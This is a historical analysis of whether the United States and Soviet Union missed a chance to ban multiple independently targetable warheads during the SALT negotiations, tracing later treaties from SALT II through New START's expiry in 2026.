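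The rest of the American offer was also hard for the Soviets to accept. It would have limited each side to 1,710 land-based and submarine missiles, the American total at the time, and then cut 100 launchers a year for seven years. The Soviets would have lost land-based missiles they had just built, while the United States kept nuclear forces in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had warned Nixon before the talks that the Soviets could never agree to such large cuts.

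### McCloy's protest and the end of the tests

Smith cabled from Vienna on 20 May to ask for more freedom to explore how the Soviets might react to changes in the American position, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Ten days later, John McCloy, who chaired a committee of outside advisers on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could safely monitor bans on both MIRVs and ABMs without on-site inspection. The State Department, ACDA and Kissinger's own scientific advisers agreed.

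McCloy wrote again on 27 June to complain that the American proposal exposed the government to the charge that its offer was unreasonable, and that the government was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". He also doubted that the two sides could negotiate a ban on MIRVs later if they separated the issue from the rest of the talks. When he wrote, an operating squadron already had the first Minuteman IIIs, and the United States finished its tests that summer.

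The ABM talks went better. One of the American proposals in April was to limit each country to a single ABM system around its capital. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have made it easier to ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviets welcomed the idea. Laird and Sonnenfeldt then worried that if the news leaked, Congress would see even less reason to pay for Safeguard.

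A small Soviet ABM system was also useful to supporters of MIRVs. Packard wrote to Kissinger on 2 July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept a system around Moscow. This gave the White House and the Pentagon a reason to prefer low limits on ABMs to a complete ban.

### Last attempts, 1970–1971

Once the American tests were over, a ban on tests alone would have restricted only the Soviet Union. Kieninger thinks Soviet leaders could have accepted a ban only if it covered testing, production and deployment.

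At Helsinki on 13 November 1970, the Soviets renewed their offer to ban the production and deployment of MIRVs. McCloy's committee recommended adding a ban on flight tests, which it believed would give the United States an adequate way to monitor the Soviets, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The committee also noted that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection.

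American MIRVs were already in service by the end of 1970. Under a ban, the Soviets would have needed assurance that the Americans had removed them, and only on-site inspection could have provided it.

Others hoped that limiting missile defences (ABMs) would lead to a ban on MIRVs. In December 1970 the Soviets formally proposed reaching an ABM agreement first and leaving offensive weapons for later, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, suggested that a complete ABM ban could open the way to a MIRV ban, and Smith took up the idea in January 1971. Two days later Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin a different deal, under which the Soviets would keep their defences around Moscow and the United States would build three sites to protect missiles. Burr notes that Kissinger privately admitted having "no military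 rationale" for such sites.

In May McCloy warned Nixon that limiting only the number of missiles would allow a new competition in MIRVs. Later that month Nixon announced a compromise with Moscow to limit ABMs by treaty and, at the same time, accept some restraint on offensive weapons. In July the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out Smith about a complete ABM ban. Smith wanted to propose one at once, but Nixon refused because he did not want to return to negotiating a comprehensive agreement.

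Kieninger calls this perhaps the last chance to ban both ABMs and MIRVs. The chance was probably small, because Semenov was asking about ABMs, and by then a MIRV ban would have required the United States to withdraw MIRVs it had already deployed.

### What the 1972 agreements allowed

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty prohibited a national missile defence and allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The two countries reduced the limit to one site each in 1974.

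The Interim Agreement was to last five years. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, it prohibited new ICBM silos and let either side add submarine launchers only by giving up older ones. Kieninger puts the Soviet total at 1,607 ICBM launchers and 740 submarine launchers, and the American total at 1,054 and 656. Both sides could modernise their missiles, within limits on the size of the silos. The US Air Force could therefore replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried three warheads in the same silo.

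Nixon's staff defended the lower American missile totals by pointing to MIRVs. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. But in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the staff prepared for the criticism, among others, that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in the number of missiles.

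### Kissinger's explanation

In his essay in Time, Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. He also pointed out that Johnson had made the original decision, but accepted that it became irrevocable under Nixon.

His first reason was that MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme while the Soviets were quickly building more missiles, and opposition to the Vietnam War made Congress unlikely to pay for another. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker because Smith wanted to trade MIRVs for an end to the Soviet build-up, not give them up for nothing. In November 1969 he told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing the Soviets might consider a fair exchange for stopping their missile programme.

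The second was that the administration doubted the Soviets could make warheads accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. Some officials did believe this, but the administration was asking Congress to fund Safeguard on the grounds that large Soviet missiles endangered Minuteman. Safeguard survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie. If Kissinger really thought the danger was remote, the main public argument for Safeguard was much weaker than the administration claimed.

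His remaining reason, that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, is hard to square with Smith's instructions for Helsinki.

Kieninger believes that Nixon and Kissinger designed the April 1970 offer so that it would satisfy Congress and Moscow would refuse it. The best evidence is that they afterwards kept the demand for inspection, which McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientists had told them was unnecessary, and never tried to trade it for a test ban. Yet at the meeting in June 1969 Nixon had said they should raise on-site inspection and get something in return if they gave it up.

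Part of this has a more innocent explanation. The Joint Chiefs had insisted on inspection since 1967, and Nixon would have struggled to get the Senate to approve a treaty they called unsafe. Still, a president who wanted the ban could have asked his negotiators to find out what the Soviets would accept instead. It seems very likely that Nixon and Kissinger did not want the Soviets to agree, though they may not have written every term with that in mind.

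In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. He had received warnings, including the forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads that Lynn sent him in June 1969. Kissinger seems to have concentrated on which side would have more warheads, and in June 1972 he assured senators that the United States would stay ahead for the five years of the agreement. He was right, but Smith had been worried about the safety of the silos, which a lead in warheads did not protect.

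## Would the Soviet Union have accepted a ban on multiple warheads?

Nixon never offered the Soviet Union a MIRV ban that it could plausibly have signed, so the charge that he lost an opportunity rests on a guess about how Soviet leaders would have answered. Russian archives and specialists have since provided fairly good dates for the Soviet MIRV programme, which show how much those leaders would have had to give up, but there is much less evidence about whether they would have been willing to do so.

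### The Soviet programme up to 1973

Soviet engineers began with multiple warheads that they could not aim separately. Around 1967 the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, started work on fitting three of them to its heavy R-36 missile, which Americans called the SS-9. In the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Alexey Arbatov, an arms control scholar, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general of the rocket forces, write that flight tests of this version ended in 1970 and deployment began in 1971.

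The Soviet Union developed true MIRVs later. Yuzhnoye proposed a MIRVed successor to the R-36 in 1968, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M family*, and the government approved it in 1969 as the R-36M. Engineers first fired its main engine in April 1970, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M missile*. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals in Vienna that same month. Two lighter MIRVed missiles, the MR UR-100 and the UR-100N, entered development in 1970, according to the archive documents in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. They first flew at the end of 1972.

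American accounts date the first Soviet MIRV tests to 1973. Accounts that give a different date may also be right, because a new missile may fly several times before it releases separately aimed warheads. Podvig counts ten R-36Ms in service in 1974, with eight warheads each, but Arbatov and Dvorkin date deployment to 1975. The Soviet navy had no MIRVs until 1977.

| | American programme | Soviet programme |
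|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | First MIRV flight test | A design bureau's proposal, made that year |
| June 1969 | Seven of 28 planned Minuteman tests flown | R-36M approved that year |
| April 1970 | First Minuteman III in its silo; tests almost finished | First firing of the R-36M's engine; lighter missiles in early design |
| End of 1972 | MIRVs in service for two years | First flights of the lighter missiles |

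The Soviets were still more than three years from flying a MIRV in June 1969, when General Wheeler warned Nixon that they might already be satisfied with theirs.

These dates also show that a temporary halt would have done little to disrupt the Soviet programme. If both sides had suspended MIRV tests for two years from April 1970, the suspension would have ended before any Soviet MIRV missile was ready to fly. Soviet engineers would have lost only the last tests of the three-warhead SS-9, and only if the terms covered that missile. A permanent ban would have ended the programme. Soviet leaders might therefore well have accepted a suspension without being willing to give up MIRVs for good.

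### Who decided in Moscow

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet soldiers, designers and politicians fought over nuclear strategy so bitterly that people called it the "small civil war". Most Soviet missiles stood in weak silos that a distant nuclear explosion could destroy, so they were useful mainly for striking first. The dispute was over whether to keep this force or build one that could survive an attack and retaliate. The leadership eventually chose MIRVed missiles in stronger silos, and planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. The Soviet Union would presumably have found a ban easier to accept before this decision than after it.

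Podvig concludes that the new missiles were mainly for retaliation. The low accuracy of the first ones supports this. American intelligence estimated their circular error at about 470 metres, but Soviet documents give 650 to 700. If an error of 470 metres gave a warhead a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an error of 700 metres would have cut that chance to about 34 per cent. Arbatov and Dvorkin, however, think the Soviet military welcomed the ability to threaten American silos and constantly looked for advantages in fighting a nuclear war.

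They also write that it would have been "heretical" in high government circles to suggest that such weapons might make war more likely. If so, Smith's best argument for a ban, that MIRVs would make both countries less safe, would have persuaded few people in Moscow. Soviet leaders would have needed another reason to agree, most likely the chance to stop the American programme.

The design bureaux were another obstacle. Yuzhnoye built the MR UR-100, and a Moscow bureau under Vladimir Chelomei built the UR-100N. Each had patrons near the top of the government. Their rivalry became known as the "dispute of the century", according to Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile*. Soviet leaders meant to pick one missile by comparing the designs, but they put off the choice until after flight tests and eventually deployed both. Podvig thinks they approved the three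 MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy the bureaux and to save money on converting silos.

Soviet leaders could not refuse the design bureaux their missiles, so they might have found it hard to ban multiple warheads, the missiles' main feature. But a ban need not have put the bureaux out of work. The R-36M had a single-warhead version from the start, and Yuzhnoye, the bureau that designed it, could have kept building that version.

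In 1969 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set up a commission, later known as the Big Five, to supervise the arms talks. *The Big Five* (1995), by Savel'yev and Detinov, two officials who took part in the commission's work, describes how it and a lower-level working group prepared Soviet positions. CNA's *The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024) likewise presents Soviet and Russian arms control policy as the outcome of bargaining among civilian and military bodies. Arbatov and Dvorkin write that civilian leaders, with few exceptions, were "captives of the defense establishment". If they are right, civilian leaders were in the weaker position in this bargaining.

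Brezhnev seems to have seen the danger. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the SALT II negotiations records him telling Kissinger that letting "purely military men" into the subject would lead to an unprecedented arms race. He had an interest in appearing to be the reasonable party, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would have signed in 1969.

### Signs that Moscow might have agreed

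The Soviets wanted to limit missile defences, and such limits would have weakened the case for MIRVs on both sides. In December 1969 Kissinger's adviser Sonnenfeldt reported that most observers expected them to seek a complete ABM ban. Soviet leaders were increasingly uneasy about the American MIRV programme by the late 1960s, according to South Asian Voices' *The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting on the U.S.-Soviet Strategic Relationship*.

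A ban would have stopped more American work than Soviet work. In 1969 the United States was testing MIRVs for both ICBMs and submarines and was close to deploying them, while the Soviet Union had one heavy missile in early development. However, Smith's "Stop-Where-We-Are" plan would also have halted the Soviet ICBM build-up and ruled out the Temp-2S, a mobile ICBM. The Soviet Union had just begun developing the Temp-2S, partly because Soviet silos were so vulnerable.

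Saving money may not have been a strong motive for the Soviets. GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff, 1986* (1986) summarises his view that economic considerations, along with newly achieved parity, brought them to the talks. But Arbatov and Dvorkin describe almost unlimited funds for defence, and the Soviet government later ignored a proposal by military experts to save money by modernising only one of the two lighter missiles.

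The most direct testimony comes from Garthoff, executive secretary of the American delegation. He told WGBH that senior Soviet officials had said they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban. The officials understood that the Americans had already tested a MIRV and that the Soviet Union would be unable to catch up under a ban, but they thought the benefits would justify this.

Garthoff did not name the officials, and they were giving an opinion about a decision their government never had to make. They may also have wanted to blame the Americans for the failure. Garthoff was hardly neutral, since he had helped write the State Department's 1967 proposal for a ban on new weapons tests. Still, his account is based on what Soviet officials told him, unlike most other judgments on the question.

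Garthoff also described a missed chance to find out whether the Soviets would accept a ban. The delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to the American proposal while keeping everything else in it, including the demand for inspection, but the White House refused. Garthoff accepted that Kissinger sincerely believed the Soviets were not ready for a ban, but remarked that "he wasn't sure enough to let us try".

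### Signs that it would have refused

Soviet negotiators did not mention MIRVs at Helsinki in 1969. Smith thought they might have expected Congress and public opinion to make the Americans raise the subject. The American delegation's report suggested that the Soviets were waiting for the United States to speak first because it was about to deploy them. Hostility is an unlikely explanation. Americans found the meetings almost free of propaganda, and in WGBH's *Interview with Yuriy Lebedev, 1986* (1986), Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the talks, recalled basic trust between the sides. Soviet officials may also have kept quiet because they wanted MIRVs themselves, or because the "small civil war" was still going on and they had no agreed position.

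The Soviet counterproposal of April 1970 is stronger evidence, because it would have allowed testing. Soviet engineers were more than two years away from being able to test, so the proposal seems designed to protect their right to catch up later. It may also have been an opening bid. The Americans had proposed terms that protected their own lead, and Soviet negotiators had little reason to begin by giving up the point that mattered most to them.

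Their refusal of inspectors tells us less, because nobody offered them a test ban without inspection.

In May 1973, Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing land-based MIRVs for the rest of the Interim Agreement. Kieninger reports that Brezhnev flatly rejected the idea, which would have frozen the Soviet Union behind the United States. By then the Americans had deployed their MIRVs and meant to keep them, so this was a much worse offer than a mutual ban in 1969. Brezhnev's refusal suggests that Soviet willingness to accept limits depended heavily on how far ahead the Americans were.

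### Were both sides only competing?

Kieninger quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, calling a MIRV in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor". By that reasoning, both countries should have wanted a ban, especially the Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land. But Bundy's remark is not evidence that Soviet leaders saw it that way.

Many historians doubt that governments entered SALT mainly to make nuclear war less likely. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship that presents American policy in the talks as far more competitive than older accounts did. *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987* argues that the Soviet Union, when militarily weaker, would negotiate while building up its forces and sign only once it reached parity. The study notes that Soviet secrecy and a shortage of cases limit its conclusions.

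This competitive view fits the proposals of April 1970 well, but a Soviet government that cared only about its relative position might have accepted a ban in mid-1969 and rejected the same ban a year later. In mid-1969 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles and neither side had deployed MIRVs, so a ban would have protected the parity that Soviet leaders wanted. By mid-1970 it would have left the Americans with a tested weapon and the Soviets without one.

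### Mid-1968

A MIRV ban would have been easiest to verify in 1968, when the United States had flown at most a few MIRV tests and the Soviet Union none. Johnson seemed willing to support a ban, but his officials had left it out of their negotiating position. They also wanted to freeze missile numbers, which Soviet leaders had good reason to resist until they had caught up with the United States.

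Moscow may not have been ready either. It had not yet set up the Politburo commission that would supervise its negotiators, and Kosygin had taken almost a year and a half to agree to detailed talks. The invasion of Czechoslovakia, which stopped the talks from opening, was also a Soviet decision.

Even if the talks had opened that autumn, Johnson would have had only about four months left in office. The two governments later needed two and a half years to negotiate SALT I, so they could not have finished a treaty in that time. They might have agreed to suspend tests, but Nixon would have had to continue the suspension. A victory for Hubert Humphrey, who narrowly lost the November election, would have improved the odds.

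### Mid-1969

By June 1969 Smith had worked out a detailed plan, and a test ban would still have stopped both programmes well short of completion. Soviet leaders probably had the most reason to accept a ban at this point, because they had come close to parity, their first MIRVed missile was at most an approved design, and a ban could still have prevented the Americans from finishing theirs.

But Nixon and the Joint Chiefs wanted MIRVs, and an earlier plan would not have changed that. The condition that both governments would have accepted a limit is therefore not met, whether or not the Soviet Union would have accepted one.

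### 1970–1971

Delay in 1970 ended the chance to stop MIRVs before deployment. In April, a test ban would still have prevented the last American test flights, and Garthoff's Soviet contacts thought their government would have accepted one. McCloy's committee had workable terms, but the White House was no more willing than it had been the year before. That summer the tests ended and American MIRVs entered service.

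The autumn of 1968 is therefore the best candidate for a lost opportunity, because it is the only one of these dates when the American president might have agreed, but it is still a weak candidate. Suppose there was an even chance that Johnson would overrule the Joint Chiefs, that Moscow would accept a suspension of tests, and that the next president would keep it. The chance of all three would be one in eight, and even odds are generous for Nixon keeping a suspension he inherited.

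### What could settle the question

The most useful document would be the Politburo's instructions to Semenov for Helsinki in November 1969 or Vienna in April 1970, if they covered how to respond to an American offer to stop MIRV tests without inspection. An order to accept, or even to ask Moscow for further instructions, would greatly strengthen the case against Nixon. An order to refuse would leave almost no case for those dates, although governments sometimes abandon such instructions when they receive a real offer. Records of the commission's debates would help show whether a refusal was a bargaining position or a settled decision.

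Historians would need whatever Soviet officials prepared for the cancelled 1968 talks to judge whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban that year. The papers Podvig used are unlikely to contain much of this, because they belonged to Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry adviser who took up his post in the party's Central Committee only in 1974, the year the first Soviet MIRVs entered service.

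## Could the spread of multiple warheads be reversed afterwards?

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and by 1976 it had more warheads on land-based missiles, the main threat to silos, than the United States did. The United States kept the lead that Kissinger had predicted in 1972 only in total warheads. Washington and Moscow tried for the next three decades to limit MIRVs, and in 1993 they signed a treaty to remove them from land-based missiles altogether.

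### The growth in warheads

The best Soviet figures come from Kataev's papers, which Podvig used in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. They list how many missiles of each type were in service and how many warheads each carried, which gives these approximate totals:

| Warheads on land-based missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| 1976 | 2,200 | 3,150 |
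| 1980 | 2,200 | 6,000 |
| 1990 | 2,450 | 6,450 |

The Soviet figure for 1980 includes 840 warheads on missiles that each scattered three over a single target. The Soviet figure for 1970 leaves out some older missiles.

Between 1970 and 1980 the number of Soviet missiles on the list grew only from about 1,250 to 1,400, so almost all the new warheads came from loading more onto each missile. With one warhead per missile, the Soviet Union would have had 1,400 warheads in 1980 instead of 6,000. A ban might not have kept the total that low, because a Soviet government without MIRVs might have refused to freeze its number of silos in 1972.

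The Americans kept their overall lead because they had many more warheads on submarines and bombers, but the lead shrank. In 1972 Haig counted 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. In September 1990, when the two governments exchanged data for a new treaty, they counted 10,563 American warheads and 10,271 Soviet ones.

The number of Soviet ICBM warheads had stopped growing by the mid-1980s, at almost exactly the level Soviet planners had chosen around 1970. American intelligence did not foresee this. Podvig reports a high forecast in 1974 of 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, and a forecast in 1981–82 of about 10,000 by 1988.

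### Ceilings in place of a ban

When the SALT II talks opened in November 1972, officials in Washington were still discussing a MIRV ban. The Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, lists the ban alongside a cap on the number of MIRVed missiles and annual limits on each side's missile tests and production. After Brezhnev rejected Kissinger's May 1973 proposal to halt Soviet tests of land-based MIRVs, the negotiators mostly discussed how many MIRVed missiles each side could have.

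American officials also disagreed about what to count. Soviet missiles had a much larger throw weight than American ones, meaning they could carry a heavier load of warheads and equipment. In August 1974 Kissinger suggested letting the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American advantage in MIRVed ones. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, told him that "MIRV's are a lot of crap". He thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles were too small and inaccurate to destroy silos, as Poseidon missiles were. He wanted to cut Soviet throw weight, but the Soviets had little reason to give up their largest missiles without getting something in return.

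That November, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union had ten MIRVed missiles in service that year, according to Podvig's table. The United States was heading for 1,046, made up of 550 Minuteman IIIs and the missiles on 31 Poseidon submarines. The agreement therefore let both countries finish the programmes they had already planned. Kieninger writes that opposition to détente and quarrels within the administration kept Ford from seeking ratification of even this agreement.

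President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It kept the limit of 1,320 but now counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles toward it, and it allowed at most 820 MIRVed ICBMs, with no more than ten warheads on each. For verification, the treaty counted every missile as MIRVed if its type had ever been flight-tested with MIRVs. Each side could watch the other's tests and count its silos, so neither had to look inside a missile.

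This avoided the problem that had made a ban seem impossible after deployment. But under the same rule, a complete ban would have required the United States to scrap every Minuteman III, including any that carried a single warhead.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, which never came into force. Both governments still said they would respect its main limits, and the United States did so until 1986. Kataev's figures, counted by the treaty's rule, give the Soviet Union 818 MIRVed ICBMs in 1985, two below the ceiling. This suggests the limit mattered, but Soviet negotiators may have agreed to a number that already fitted their plans. Podvig thinks internal factors held the programme back more than treaties did.

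### The treaty that would have removed them

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The treaty let inspectors look at the front of a missile to check how many warheads it carried. In 1969 American agencies had thought the Soviet Union would very probably refuse such inspections.

The two sides may not have come to agree about MIRVs. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that each used its own idea of strategic stability to justify the limits that suited it. In the American view, the main source of instability was heavy land-based missiles, which the Soviet Union had and the United States did not.

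In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles. Potter had thought in 1977 that such a ban might still be possible. Under the treaty, the United States would have retired its 50 new MX missiles, which carried ten warheads each, and reduced each Minuteman III to one warhead. It could have kept MIRVs on its submarines, which carried most of its missile warheads.

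Russia would have given up much more than the United States under START II. In 1990, about 5,600 of the 6,450 Soviet ICBM warheads were on MIRVed missiles. To match the Americans under the treaty, Russia would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles when it had very little money.

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and only on the condition that the United States accept several agreements about the 1972 ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on those agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002 to build a missile defence, and Russia announced the next day that START II no longer bound it.

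In some ways START II is a better example of an opportunity lost through delay than the ban Smith proposed in 1969. Both presidents had signed the treaty, and inspectors could have verified compliance. Between 1993 and 2000, NATO's expansion and its war over Kosovo made Russian politicians more hostile to such agreements. But many of them had disliked the terms from the beginning, so an earlier vote might have failed.

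The United States later removed its land-based MIRVs, though no treaty required it to. It retired the last MX in 2005 and took the extra warheads off the last Minuteman III in 2014. Russia kept its land-based MIRVs and developed new ones.

### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The president could then retaliate against Soviet cities, but the Soviets would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. New American missiles meant to fix this would not arrive until later in the 1980s, and people called the years in between a "window of vulnerability". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, Kissinger gave credence to the idea and expected five to seven dangerous years.

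As early as 1972, the Joint Chiefs thought such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to the Department of Defense history, and the Air Force, which operated the missiles, considered the danger grossly exaggerated. National Security Council staff pointed out that American submarines would survive in any case.

But the official estimates became more alarming after 1976, when a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged the intelligence agencies' view of Soviet accuracy and intentions. By 1978 the agencies projected that, ten years later, only about 17 of 1,000 American missiles would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads aimed at each silo, while about 670 Soviet missiles would survive an American attack.

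Podvig compared these estimates with Soviet records. The agencies put the circular error of the improved missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 metres, but in flight tests it was about 400. By the standard formula, if two warheads with an error of 250 metres destroy a silo 78 per cent of the time, two with an error of 400 metres do so only about 45 per cent of the time. The Soviets also flew these tests over about 6,300 kilometres, less than the distance to American silos, so the error in a war might have been larger.

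The agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, assuming they could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. The strongest could withstand 1,500, and two-fifths could withstand 150 or less. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos only barely reached in 1991 the level the agencies had credited it with ten years earlier.

His figures for accuracy and silo strength are strong evidence because Soviet officials recorded them for their own use. They show that the window did not exist, but MIRVs were still a threat. Even a 45 per cent chance of destroying each silo would have meant losing about 450 American missiles, and the threat grew as Soviet accuracy improved. In 1969 Smith's agency was roughly right about how many warheads the Soviets could build, but the warheads' accuracy improved more slowly than people later feared.

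The Soviets drew similar conclusions about the United States. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recall satellite photographs of American silos that looked poorly protected and close together. The Soviet high command concluded that the Americans must intend to fire first, because missiles in those silos would not survive an attack.

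### What it cost

The clearest harm is that both countries had to maintain thousands of extra warheads, which would have killed many more people in a war.

Some of the spending that multiple warheads led to is also easy to trace. The fear that Minuteman silos were vulnerable helped justify the MX and the Trident II submarine missile, and later contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Carter wanted to hide 200 MX missiles by moving them among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. Reagan's government dropped the plan and put 50 in existing Minuteman silos, even though the MX had been justified partly by the vulnerability of those silos. But both countries would have replaced their ageing missiles anyway, and adding warheads to a missile was cheaper than building more missiles, so nobody can say how much a ban would have saved.

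MIRVs also damaged the talks. Critics of SALT II complained that it preserved the Soviet advantage in throw weight, which MIRVs had made more dangerous. The treaty might still have been ratified if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan.

The evidence that MIRVs made war more likely is much weaker. The theory is sound, because MIRVs gave both sides more reason to fire early in a crisis, and the Soviet Union worked on systems that would let it launch while under attack. In September 1983 one of its new warning satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. A more nervous officer might have caused a disaster, but that could also have happened with single-warhead missiles. No war occurred, and historians cannot measure how much MIRVs raised the risk of one.

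### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed MIRVs but capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, which Russia suspended during the war in Ukraine. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year.

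Donald Trump declined to extend the New START treaty. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026), which defends that decision, quotes him calling the treaty badly negotiated and saying that it "is being grossly violated". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement without China was impossible, but China refuses to join talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

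According to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. But in September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that Trump's government had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China since the treaty expired. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

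The United States could put extra warheads back on its missiles fairly easily. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 3,700 warheads, with 1,770 deployed and most of the others stored for possible use on missiles and aircraft. All 400 Minuteman IIIs had a single warhead in February 2026, but the Air Force said it was ready to add more if ordered, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. Loading three on each missile would add 800 warheads.

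Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that the Air Force flew a Minuteman III with two unarmed reentry vehicles on 3 March. The flight showed that the missile could still carry multiple reentry vehicles, but did not commit the government to deploying it that way.

Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that the Navy has begun putting more ICBMs on some submarines. Submarines do not carry ICBMs, so this probably refers to submarine-launched missiles in tubes the Navy had closed to comply with New START.

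Russia can also add warheads to missiles it already has. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that without a treaty each country will probably plan for the worst the other could do.

MIRVs have also spread to countries that none of these treaties covered. China has had them on some of its silo-based DF-5 missiles since about 2015, and its mobile DF-41 can carry several warheads. India first tested a MIRV on its Agni-V missile in March 2024. Pakistan announced a test of its shorter-range Ababeel in January 2017 and said it needed multiple warheads because of growing missile defences in the region. American officials had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

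## Are weapons easier to limit before deployment or after it?

Whether a weapon is easier to limit before or after deployment depends on which obstacle matters most, because some obstacles grow with time and others shrink. The American and Russian presidents agreed to remove land-based MIRVs in 1993, more than twenty years after the first of these missiles entered service. The two governments came much closer to a ban then than in 1970, when the weapon was new. Other weapons were easier to limit in their early years.

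### Five ways a chance can close

Delay can create at least five obstacles to limiting a weapon. People who regret the failure to ban MIRVs usually think of one, that the weapon became impossible to observe. But a country that is behind may also refuse a freeze that would keep it there, and a country that is ahead may refuse to give up its lead. Armed services, firms and legislators may come to depend on the weapon. A treaty also can't remove the knowledge engineers have gained from tests.

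| | Atomic energy, 1944–1949 | MIRVs, 1967–1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon becomes impossible to observe | Gradually, as past production grew; the talks failed first | Yes, once the American tests ended |
| Country behind refuses a freeze | Yes, probably throughout | Probably not in mid-1969; increasingly from 1970 |
| Country ahead keeps its lead | Yes | Yes, and this was the main obstacle |
| People acquire a stake | To some extent: Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in 1946 | Yes: the Joint Chiefs in Washington, the design bureaux in Moscow |
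| Tests produce lasting knowledge | Yes, from 1945 | Yes, for the United States from 1970 |

In both cases the leading country was unwilling to give up its advantage before the weapon became hard to observe. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, governments use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, so a leader may still negotiate for limits on whatever its rival does best. The Americans did this in April 1970, when they asked for deep cuts in Soviet launchers.

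Most of these obstacles can also disappear. The Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles by about 1970, and START I, signed in 1991, allowed inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried. Legislators do not always defend a weapon; the Senate, for example, backed Brooke's resolution. Knowledge does not disappear, but a treaty can still work if it stops something that others can see, such as building or testing.

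### The hydrogen bomb, 1952

A test ban could also have stopped the hydrogen bomb at an early stage. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop one. They thought other countries would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the weapon, though American physicists did not find a workable design until 1951.

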